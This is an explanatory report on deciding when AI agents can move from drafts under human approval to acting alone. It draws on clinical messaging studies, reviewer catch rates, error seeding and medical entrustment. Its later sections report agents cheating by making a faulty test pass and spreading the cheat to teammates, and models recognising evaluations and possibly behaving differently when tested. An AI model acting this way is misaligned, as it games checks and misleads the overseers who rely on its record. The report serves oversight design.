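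Sorting thousands of edits by hand is slow, but software can do part of it. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) describes a language model that labels clinicians' edits to hospital summaries and separates changes to clinical content from the rest. Its labels for whether the record supported the text agreed with clinicians' labels in 75% to 80% of cases. That may be good enough to choose which edits a doctor should look at, but it is too low for the labels to be the only count of dangerous errors. The clinical category also groups shortened text with corrected facts.

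Drafts that need less editing are not always safer. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages and expected drafts from two hospital-run models to need less editing than Epic's. The hospital's models scored higher mainly on completeness and empathy, with smaller differences in correctness. A hospital that switched models might therefore see its edit rate fall a lot while the number of wrong statements fell only slightly.

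Message types also differ in less obvious ways than the refill example suggests. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (2025) covers 139 general and 62 clerical messages. The drafts had problems gathering information in 37% of the general messages and 13% of the clerical ones, as one might expect. But problems delivering information were more common in the clerical messages, at 53% compared with 40% in the general ones. A hospital that assumed clerical messages were a safe place to start would need to check that with its own drafts.

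### Why a low acceptance rate need not mean poor drafts

Clinicians leave some good drafts unused because typing a reply is quicker. When one Stanford clinician's patient needed a refill, the AI drafted almost a whole letter, but the clinician would have written one sentence saying the refill was on its way. Physicians can also rate drafts highly in a test but use few of them at work. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (2024), 16 primary care physicians rated AI drafts as comparable in quality to human replies. At about the same time, clinicians in the live pilots were ignoring at least four in five drafts.

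The best evidence on this point comes from Seegmiller and colleagues, who asked how much editing a colleague's reply would need if a doctor used it as a draft. Their score, 2PR / (P + R), combines precision (P), the share of the draft the doctor would keep, and recall (R), the share of the doctor's own reply that the draft already covers. If a doctor would keep two sentences of a ten-sentence draft, and those cover two of the five sentences the doctor wanted to write, P is 0.2, R is 0.4 and the score is about 0.27.

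The best commercial model in the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that listed the usual themes of a clinician's reply, scored 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. One clinician's reply, used as a draft for another, scored 0.24. A model's draft can therefore be about as close to what a doctor wants to send as a colleague's reply is, and the doctor would still rewrite most of it.

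The model's drafts covered 43% of what the doctor wanted, compared with 25% for a colleague's reply, but they also contained more text that the doctor would have to delete. The doctor would have kept only 20% of the model's text and 26% of the colleague's.

The comparison with colleagues has limits. Paid clinicians who were not in a hurry wrote three replies to each of 40 partly synthetic messages, and a language model matched the sentences. The comparison also measured edits, not time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the university's article about the research, reports that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply. That is possible, but in the Indian study, editing an answer took about as long as writing one from scratch.

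Doctors also discard drafts for good reasons. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, ran an automatic error checker on 1,570 Stanford drafts. It flagged 36 errors in the 132 drafts that clinicians had used, or 0.27 per draft, and 989 in the 1,438 they had discarded, or 0.69 per draft. The checker is imprecise, and its error labels exactly matched a physician's for only half of a test sample. Still, the difference suggests that clinicians were rejecting worse drafts and not just ignoring the tool.

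The used drafts understate the error rate of an agent acting alone, which would send every draft. Across all 1,570 drafts, the checker flagged an average of 0.65 errors per draft, more than twice the rate among the used ones.

### Which promotions the rates could support

Acceptance rates are reasonable evidence for moving an agent from suggestions to drafts, or for offering drafts to more departments. At that step, a poor draft mainly wastes the time a doctor spends reading it, as long as the doctor notices what is wrong. If neurologists start from nearly every draft and oncologists from few, the hospital can keep the tool in neurology and find out what the oncologists dislike.

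To decide whether to promote an agent to the approval step, the hospital needs to know what share of all drafts doctors send unchanged, counted separately for each message type. In the Afshar pilot, that share was at most 2.6% for patient messages as a whole, which is far too low. A narrow type might qualify, such as confirming an appointment that the clinic has already booked. The share should be high for each of several reviewers, because one who edits almost nothing can raise the average. Doctors should also have found no dangerous errors in the drafts they used. Someone should read a sample of the discarded drafts too, because a doctor who discards a dangerous draft and starts again leaves no edit to count.

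None of these rates can justify letting the agent act alone, even for a narrow type of message. They reflect only the errors that doctors noticed, and not every doctor reads closely. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 survey of health professionals who use AI for clinical documents, respondents said they checked an average of 70% of its outputs line by line. Even if doctors caught every error, and 300 drafts sent unchanged contained no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous errors could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent capped at 100 replies a day could send an average of one dangerous reply a day.

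Acceptance and edit rates are more useful for demoting an agent than for promoting it. If the same doctors suddenly use far fewer drafts after a model update, or start correcting doses in them, the hospital has good reason to move the agent down a step before it knows the cause.

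## Doctors shown faulty drafts: why results under human approval overstate readiness

A hospital can't tell from its own records how many bad drafts its doctors miss, because a draft with a missed error is logged as a good one. Counting the misses requires knowing beforehand which drafts are wrong. In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages each, with AI-written replies to review, edit and send. The researchers knew beforehand that four of the 18 drafts contained errors.

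Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors. One draft had a typo in a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, the 20 doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Their catch rate, the share of real errors that a reviewer notices, was therefore about one in three. At least 13 doctors (65%) missed each error, and only one caught all four.

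Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that the doctor checked the medical content. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

This was a small study with four errors and invented patients, and doctors may read more carefully when the patient is real. But 22% of the drafts were faulty, probably far more than in an ordinary inbox, and human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when they are rare. Biro and colleagues suspect that the many good drafts made the doctors less attentive. This is automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it usually works.

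### Why a falling correction rate can mislead

Companies often judge an agent by its correction rate, the share of its outputs that reviewers marked as needing correction. If reviewers never "correct" an output that was right, this rate equals the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch.

Suppose an agent gets 8% of its outputs wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors. Out of 1,000 outputs, 80 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 48, and the other 32 go out. If the company then lets the agent act alone, all 80 go out, although a manager who had looked only at customer complaints would have expected 32.

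Now suppose the reviewer grows complacent and catches only 30%. Recorded corrections halve to 2.4%, although the agent is no better.

| | Error rate | Catch rate | Corrections recorded | Errors sent under approval | Errors sent acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8% | 60% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 8% |
| The reviewer grows complacent | 8% | 30% | 2.4% | 5.6% | 8% |
| The agent improves | 4% | 60% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 4% |

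Corrections can fall because the agent has improved or because the reviewer has become complacent. A company that promotes agents when corrections fall could therefore promote one because its reviewer had stopped reading. If reviewers caught errors at the rate found in the Biro simulation, a correction rate of 2.4% would mean that about 7% of outputs were wrong.

High approval rates can also overstate an agent's readiness. Developers approve nearly all permission requests from coding agents, but in interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), some said they clicked through familiar prompts or skipped the review under time pressure.

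Unnecessary corrections push the correction rate the other way. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system that rates teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. At those rates, a reviewer of 1,000 outputs with 80 errors would flag about 35 of the errors and 92 correct outputs. The correction rate would be 12.7%, well above the true error rate of 8%, and most of the corrections would be mistakes. So a correction rate can't be converted into an error rate without measuring how often the reviewer misses errors and how often they object to good work.

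### Experiments on people overseeing agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write six short Python functions each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks and failed a visible check in another two. In the last two, it passed the checks but had a silent defect, breaking a less obvious requirement or failing in an unusual case. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

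The catch rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Advanced Python programmers did better than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the 1-of-11 figure, so the true drop could be much smaller, though a support worker who has just approved 400 correct refunds has had far longer to relax than these participants did.

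Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of that difference is the time it takes to fix a defect. A company could still log how long its reviewers take. If review times and corrections fall together, it should suspect that reviewers are checking less carefully before it concludes that the agent has improved.

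Giving reviewers more information does not reliably solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve supervised attempts ended in a wrong answer. The team then built a display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed one. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. AWS's advice to show reviewers the reasons for an action is still sensible, but plausible reasons can also make a wrong action more convincing.

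Training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. Because only half their cases had flawed advice, the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger still.

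The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that looks a lot like an agent's trial period. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 80% when the suggestion was right to 20% when it was wrong, and the most experienced readers' share fell from 82% to 46%. Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall was due to them. But a successful trial period could make reviewers catch fewer of an agent's errors, and the trial's results depend on how many they catch.

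Replacing the person with a second AI doesn't necessarily help. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a Claude model as a reviewer of drafts that contained financial figures, 30% of which had a planted error. When told the error rate was 3%, the model looked up about seven fewer figures per draft. An AI reviewer told that an agent has an excellent record may therefore check that agent's work less.

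Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automation weakens the judgment that oversight requires. The most direct evidence cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) comes from colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI detection, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures done without AI, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall. If support workers lose practice in the same way, a shop that demotes its agent after a bad month may find its reviewers less skilled than before.

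### What changes when approval ends

Even with a perfect reviewer, an agent's record under approval could look better than its later work without approval, because approval affects which cases the agent handles and what happens after it makes a mistake.

Workers often give the agent the easy cases. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund requests, and the agent would get 2% of the 700 simple ones wrong and 20% of the 300 complicated ones. If workers keep the complicated requests for themselves, the agent's recorded error rate is 2%. If it handled everything, it would make 74 mistakes, or 7.4%. The shop can avoid overestimating the agent by promoting it only for simple requests, but then the shop needs a way to sort requests that doesn't depend on workers' instinct.

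Approval also stops one error from causing the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes contamination, in which an agent keeps a wrong result and uses it again, from a cascade, in which one error influences several later ones. A refund agent might enter the wrong delivery date for a kettle. A worker who notices the mistake at the approval step corrects it before it affects later decisions. An agent acting alone could use the wrong date to refuse the refund, cite the refusal when the customer complains, and then flag the customer for making repeated claims.

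The longer an agent runs unsupervised, the more likely it is to make an error. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, a ten-step task has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a fifty-step task about 39%. A record built from short, supervised tasks therefore can't be applied directly to long, unsupervised ones.

Volume usually rises too, since a worker's reading speed no longer limits it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency whose better screening halves its error rate, but whose harmful approvals still rise by half because it receives three times as many applications. If the refund agent drafts 100 refunds a day with an 8% error rate, 8 wrong ones go out if nobody catches any. At 2,000 a day, it would send 40 wrong refunds even if its error rate had fallen to 2%.

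Fraudsters also adapt. While a worker reads every request, someone who submits fifty similar false claims will probably be noticed. Once the shop pays refunds under $50 automatically, claims for $49 become worth trying, and a fraudster who finds wording that works can keep using it. The trial record contains few such claims because few people had a reason to make them during the trial.

Finally, the model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from evaluations and from real use and asked which were which. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

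Li and colleagues measured whether models recognize a test, but not whether they behave better in one. They cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to this awareness and the models' safety-related behavior changed. An agent at the approval step has an obvious clue, because the software pauses and waits for a person. Telling the agent that the work is real may not help much. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions described a real deployment still indicated 15% to 55% of the time that they were in an evaluation.

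### Vaid's experiments on cheating among agents

Companies also tend to test an agent alone and then put it to work beside others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how much this matters in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by making the faulty test pass.

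When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave them a shared file of their teammates' earlier work, in which software labeled any code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those figures are for gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model that Vaid used in most of the experiments. After seeing a single accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra cheated 58% of the time, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat. The effect depends heavily on the model, so a company that switches models would have to test for it again.

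An approval log could have the same effect as Vaid's shared file if other agents can read it. A reviewer who misses two thirds of the errors marks them as approved, and the agents may then treat them as precedents. Better reviewing only reduces the problem. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat (34%) cheated too. Reversing an approval later also has a limited effect, since a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying only from 96% to 68%.

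The timing of warnings made a large difference. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted. Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Keeping rejected work out of the shared file also seems sensible, though Vaid has not tested this.

Cheating did not spread on every problem. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but when the same networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All of the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Cheating here meant breaking a rule to get work accepted, and nothing in these experiments suggests that honest mistakes, such as a refund agent misreading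 a date, would spread in the same way. For rule-breaking, though, an agent's good behavior when working alone was a very poor guide to its behavior in a team.

### Seeded errors

A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by repeating Biro and colleagues' test during normal work. It places seeded errors, or known mistakes, among the items waiting for approval and counts how many the reviewers find. If they find 30 of 50, the catch rate is about 60%. Dividing a correction rate of 4.8% by 0.6 then gives an error rate of 8%. With only 50 seeded errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%, so the error rate could be from 6.6% to 10.4%. The software also has to block any seeded error that a reviewer approves, or a hospital's test could send a patient the wrong dose.

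Gan and Gan point out that seeding errors measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error someone thought to seed. They also advise counting false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Realistic errors are hard to invent. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI models on 100 errors planted in psychology papers, and the models caught them too easily. To make harder errors, the researchers had to delete information, such as a sentence explaining how a paper's main measure was calculated. The errors in the two most dangerous drafts in the Biro simulation were also omissions. A hospital that planted only misspelled drug names in drafts might measure a high catch rate and wrongly conclude that few dangerous drafts were getting through.

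The number of seeded errors also affects the catch rate. If one item in ten has a planted mistake but only one in a hundred has a real one, reviewers find errors often enough to stay alert. That is good for customers, but the measured catch rate will be higher than it was before seeding started. Feedback may have a similar effect. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results, though practice could explain some of the gain.

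### Two independent reviewers

Capture-recapture is a method that ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. Two reviewers who check the same outputs separately can estimate the number of errors in the same way:

total errors ≈ (errors A found × errors B found) / errors both found

Suppose reviewer A finds 48 errors in 1,000 outputs, reviewer B finds 40, and 24 are on both lists. A found 24 of B's 40, which suggests that A catches 60% of all errors. The estimated total is therefore 48 × 40 / 24 = 80 errors. Together the reviewers found 64 different errors, so about 16 escaped both of them. This method uses the errors that the agent really makes, so none have to be planted.

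The formula assumes that B is no more likely to catch an error A found than one A missed. This is often false. Suppose 40 of the 80 errors are obvious and 40 are subtle, and each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 40 errors, but they find about 33 of the same ones, so the formula gives a total of about 49 instead of 80. Most of the errors left out of that estimate are subtle ones like the missing diabetes warning.

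Pairing a person with an AI reviewer might reduce this problem. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of research papers flagged largely different paragraphs. But if the two look for different kinds of problem, their lists overlap too little and the estimate comes out too high. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because the other reviewer is unlikely to raise the same ones, so someone has to confirm each reported error before anyone uses the formula.

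### Answering first and shadow runs

Reviewers who write their own answer before seeing the agent's draft can't anchor that answer on the draft, but the draft can still change their minds. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumor cells in an image and then saw AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the proportion was above a threshold. In 29 others, correct advice led them to fix a wrong one. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so the rate was higher when the advice was wrong. The first answers are still useful because the company can compare them with the agent's output, knowing that the advice didn't influence them.

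This takes as long as doing the work without an agent, so it is practical only for a sample. Disagreement between the agent and the reviewer also doesn't prove that either is wrong, since Seegmiller and colleagues found that clinicians' own replies to the same message differ widely. An expert would have to judge these cases, ideally without knowing which answer was the agent's.

In a shadow run, the agent processes real cases while people do the work as usual, and nobody acts on its outputs. The company can run it on every case, including the complicated ones that workers would have kept for themselves. Its mistakes don't harm customers, and the workers never see the drafts, so the drafts can't make them complacent. A shadow run is probably the best of these methods for estimating an agent's error rate on single decisions, if someone grades the outputs carefully.

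It works less well for longer tasks. If the agent would have asked the customer for a photo of the broken kettle but the worker simply paid the refund, there is no photo, and nobody can know what the agent would have done next. It also can't show how fraudsters would adapt to the agent's decisions, or how one agent's mistakes would spread to another agent's records, because the decisions have no effect. A company can learn about those risks only by letting the agent act alone on a small number of real cases, with low caps, and having someone check a random sample soon afterwards.

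## Medical training: how supervisors decide to let a trainee work alone

A trainee doctor will eventually treat patients unsupervised, but supervisors can judge the trainee only on work they have watched or checked. Hospitals faced this problem long before companies had AI agents. Many training programs now address it through entrustment, in which a supervisor decides to let a trainee do a defined task with a stated amount of supervision. Olle ten Cate, a professor of medical education in Utrecht, introduced the method's basic unit, the entrustable professional activity, in 2005.

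### A task as the unit

An entrustable professional activity is a piece of professional work that a supervisor can hand over completely once a trainee has shown the competence to do it unsupervised (ten Cate, Chen and colleagues, 2015, *Curriculum development for the workplace using Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)*). The activity can be as small as measuring blood pressure or as large as managing a ward. Most activities require several competencies, which are qualities of a person, such as medical knowledge or communication.

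An activity qualifies only if a trainee can move from doing it under direct supervision to doing it with less. In one survey, experts proposed "minimise unnecessary diagnostic tests", which the guide rejects because it is a good habit rather than something a supervisor can hand over. A company could use the same check on an agent's permissions. "Refund orders under $50 within thirty days of delivery" would pass, but "handle refunds responsibly" would not.

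The guide includes a full description of an early activity for medical students, the routine check-up of a stable adult:

| Part of the description | Content |
|---|---|
| Included | Measuring heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood pressure and blood oxygen, explaining this to the patient, and reporting the results |
| Excluded | Patients under 18 and patients whose circulation is unstable |
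| Experience required | Every measurement at least five times |
| Evidence | An experienced professional has seen every measurement done satisfactorily at least twice, and has discussed one case with the student |
| Permission | Work with a supervisor available on request |
| Expiry | One year without practice |

This is much more specific than ExxonMobil's procedure, which has no numbers for a promotion. But little evidence supports the numbers ten Cate and his colleagues give. In 2015 no fully developed curriculum of this kind had produced evidence, so they relied on earlier literature and expert judgment.

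### Five levels of supervision

| Level | What the trainee may do | Closest step for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be present and observe | None, though a shadow run is similar |
| 2 | Act with a supervisor in the room | Approval step |
| 3 | Act with a supervisor quickly available on request | Between approval and acting alone |
| 4 | Act unsupervised, with distant oversight | Acting alone |
| 5 | Supervise junior trainees | None |

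The scale has no levels for suggesting or drafting because it measures how closely someone watches the trainee work. An agent can write a letter without being able to send it, but a trainee who puts in a drip has already done something to the patient. The closest equivalent to drafting is in a more detailed version of the scale for medical students, which divides level 2 into two stages. The student first does the task jointly with the supervisor, and later does it alone while the supervisor stands ready to step in.

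Level 2 also only roughly matches the approval step. A supervisor in the room can watch the needle going in and stop the trainee halfway, whereas someone who approves a refund sees a request beforehand and usually nothing afterwards.

A trainee at level 3 decides when to call for help, but an agent at the approval step has no such choice because the software stops it every time. Moving an agent to something like level 3 means relying on it to recognize the cases it can't handle, an ability that its record under compulsory approval doesn't measure.

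The finer scale also divides level 3. The supervisor first double-checks all of the student's findings, then only the key ones, and finally reviews them from a distance, for example by phone. Similar sublevels would be useful for agents. A shop could let its agent pay refunds and have a worker check all of them the same day, then only the unusual ones, and finally just occasional samples.

The permission ladder has no equivalent of level 5, at which a trainee may supervise others, although companies do use AI models to review other models' work. A trainee normally reaches level 5 in an activity after doing it unsupervised, but companies rarely ask whether the reviewing model could have done the original task.

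### On-the-spot permission and formal decisions

An ad hoc entrustment decision covers one occasion. For example, a supervisor might let a trainee do a procedure on one patient this afternoon, knowing that a colleague who knows the case is nearby. Supervisors often decide quickly, on gut feeling. Ten Cate and colleagues accept this because the permission has no long-term consequences.

A summative decision gives a trainee lasting permission. The hospital records it, and other people can rely on it. The guide compares it to a driver's license and recommends that several staff members sign it. In Taiwan, a committee at each of the 35 programs that train ear, nose and throat surgeons set a level for every resident in every activity twice in 2025, according to *Learning Analytics of a National Entrustable Professional Activities Platform*.

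For an agent, each click on Approve is an ad hoc decision and a promotion is a summative one. Zendesk's advice to drop approval for actions with a high acceptance rate turns a pile of ad hoc decisions directly into a summative one. A medical committee would also use the supervisors' day-to-day decisions, but would combine them with other evidence:

- written tests of knowledge, and skills tests with actors or simulation equipment
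- observations of the trainee at work, usually 5 to 15 minutes long
- opinions collected over weeks or months from colleagues, nurses and patients
- the trainee's letters, prescriptions and entries in patient records, with spot checks of their accuracy
- discussions of a case the trainee has just handled

In a case discussion, the supervisor asks what the trainee would have done if the patient had been different. These questions cover situations too rare to turn up during an observation. This is even easier with an agent, because a tester can change the delivery date or the customer's story, run the case again, and see what the agent does rather than asking it to predict.

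### Qualities other than skill

Supervisors consider more than skill when they decide whom to leave alone with a patient. ten Cate and Chen (2020), in *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision*, analyzed 13 publications on what makes supervisors trust a trainee, and grouped the answers under five headings:

- **Capability:** doing the task in varied circumstances and seeing what could go wrong.
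- **Integrity:** telling the truth, including about mistakes, and putting the patient first.
- **Reliability:** working carefully and predictably, and finishing what one has promised to do.
- **Humility:** knowing one's limits, asking for help and learning from criticism.
- **Agency:** anticipating problems and raising them without being asked.

Capability was the main condition, but supervisors had good reasons to care about the others. A skilled trainee who hides a mistake is dangerous because nobody else will correct it. Even trainees who know their limits often avoid asking for help, out of shame or because they don't want to bother a busy supervisor. For these reasons, ten Cate (2016) advises committees in *Entrustment as Assessment* to discuss integrity, reliability and humility when they consider a promotion.

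Humility probably has the clearest equivalent in an agent. A company can count how many of the cases that need a person the agent hands over, and how many easy cases it hands over unnecessarily. Vaid's experiments with a faulty test showed that integrity can be tested too.

Agency is a criterion for trainees that applies poorly to AI agents. Ten Cate and Chen count it in a trainee's favor to act on a problem outside the strict limits of the job, such as a patient whom every department refers to another. If a refund agent noticed that many kettles arrive broken, a company would want it to report the problem rather than start changing delivery contracts.

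Ten Cate and Chen also warn against turning their five headings into a rating form, because supervisors who fill in boxes may lose the overall impression that the headings are meant to support. This advice is harder to follow with agents, because a supervisor can get to know a trainee over months of working together, but an impression formed by chatting with a language model may mostly reflect how well it writes.

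### How many observations a rating needs

A single rating is a weak measure of a trainee's ability. *Direct observation of procedural skills (DOPS) assessment in diagnostic gastroscopy* examined a national set of ratings of trainees passing a camera into a patient's stomach. Differences in the trainees' ability accounted for 31% of the variation in scores. Another 43% came from differences between cases, and the remaining 26% came from the assessors, who differed in strictness and in how they judged the same trainee.

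These shares determine how reliable a trainee's average score is. If *a* assessors each watch *n* procedures:

reliability = 31 / (31 + 26/a + 43/(a × n))

A result of 1 would mean that differences between average scores came entirely from the trainees' ability. One observation gives 0.31. Three assessors who each watch three procedures give 0.70, the study's minimum. Six assessors who each watch only one procedure give 0.73, slightly more than the 0.69 from two assessors who each watch 20. Only 12% of the trainees had the nine observations from three assessors.

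Ratings on entrustment scales have similar problems. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Entrustable Professional Activities Framework*, a study of respiratory nurses, differences between the nurses explained only 18% of the variation in the ratings. *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment* compared trainees' self-ratings with their supervisors' ratings of the same work. The two matched exactly 32% of the time on a nine-point scale and were within one point 66% of the time. This doesn't show how well two supervisors would agree, since trainees may judge themselves by a different standard.

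The supervisors' ratings in that study clustered toward nine, the top of the scale. The trainees may have been very good, or the supervisors may have been reluctant to give a low mark to someone they work with every day. These explanations are difficult to tell apart without an outside check on the trainees' work.

Committees do give low ratings when little depends on the rating. *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* (Schumacher, West and colleagues, 2020) reports committee ratings of 1,987 residents at 23 US pediatric programs. By the end of training, at least 90% of residents had reached the unsupervised level in only 8 of 17 activities. For common behavioral and mental health problems, 58% had reached it. Residents rated below that level can still treat such patients alone once they finish training, because their qualification covers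 the whole job.

### The US pilot with graduating students

In 2014, the Association of American Medical Colleges asked ten medical schools to test entrustment on whole classes of students. The association had defined 13 core activities that graduates should be able to do with indirect supervision (roughly level 3) when they start residency. *Comparing Entrustment Decision-Making Outcomes of the Core Entrustable Professional Activities Pilot, 2019-2020* (Brown, Moeller and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for 732 students at the four schools that supplied data in both years. The decisions were not binding, so they did not stop anyone from graduating.

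A committee could judge a student ready, progressing or not progressing, or record that it was unable to decide. "Ready" decisions rose from 43.4% of all cases in 2019 to 60.1% in 2020, partly because the share of cases that committees were unable to decide fell from about 25% to 10%. Among the cases they decided, "ready" rose from about 58% to 67%.

Committees had more evidence in the second year, when the share of decisions with at least four workplace observations rose from 20% to 42%. But across both years, about half of all "ready" decisions were made with three or fewer observations. Committees also had other information, such as reports from clinical placements. Brown and colleagues mention another possible reason for the rise in "ready" decisions, that faculty may have become used to the process and gone back to presuming that students were ready. The pilot did not measure this, but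 a company could easily slip into the same habit with an agent that everyone expects to be promoted.

Committees judged fewer than 10% of students ready in either year for five activities: entering orders and prescriptions, handing over patients, recognizing emergencies, obtaining informed consent and improving safety. Students rarely get to do these things in a hospital, so committees had little to judge. For orders and prescriptions, all 14 students with four or more observations were judged ready, compared with 1 of the 168 with fewer. The students with more observations may have been unusually good, but many of the others may have lacked the opportunity to show what they could do.

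An agent's record has the same gap if workers keep the complicated refunds for themselves. The right result for that part of the job would be "unable to decide", an option few companies seem to have.

### Student pilots

US aviation rules use a narrower permission. Before a student pilot flies alone, an instructor must give a written test on the rules and the aircraft, train the student in a set list of maneuvers and find the student competent. The instructor then signs an endorsement in the student's logbook for a specific make and model of aircraft. A student with an endorsement for a Cessna 172 can't fly a Piper Cherokee alone, though the two are similar. The endorsement is valid only if the instructor who signed it has trained the student within the previous 90 days, so a student who takes the winter off needs another flight with an instructor and a new signature.

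The rules also limit the harm a bad decision can do. A student flying alone may not carry passengers, and the instructor can add restrictions, for example on wind speed. The ban on passengers works much like a value cap, since the student can still make a serious mistake, but not with passengers aboard.

Ten Cate and colleagues suggest that permission for a medical activity should lapse after one to five years without practice. That is reasonable for a doctor, whose skills fade gradually. The pilot's endorsement suits an agent better because it names the equipment. Zeltser would reconsider an agent's permission after a significant change of model. A permission based on the endorsement would name the agent's model, instructions and tools, and lapse when any of them changed.

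### Licenses and residencies for AI

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) propose licensing medical AI somewhat as the US licenses doctors and nurse practitioners. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks, but a general language model can do many things that nobody listed when it was approved. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI systems prescribe drugs without a human signature.

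The University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute sets out the proposed stages in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*:

1. The AI passes a technical examination for each competence it is supposed to have.
2. It completes a supervised pilot, or "residency", at an accredited health system.
3. It receives a license that lists its functions, the patients it may serve and its degree of autonomy.
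4. Each hospital decides which of those functions to allow locally, and can withdraw them if results are poor.
5. The developer reruns the tests every year, and a board reviews clinical results and complaints. The board can require changes or revoke the license.

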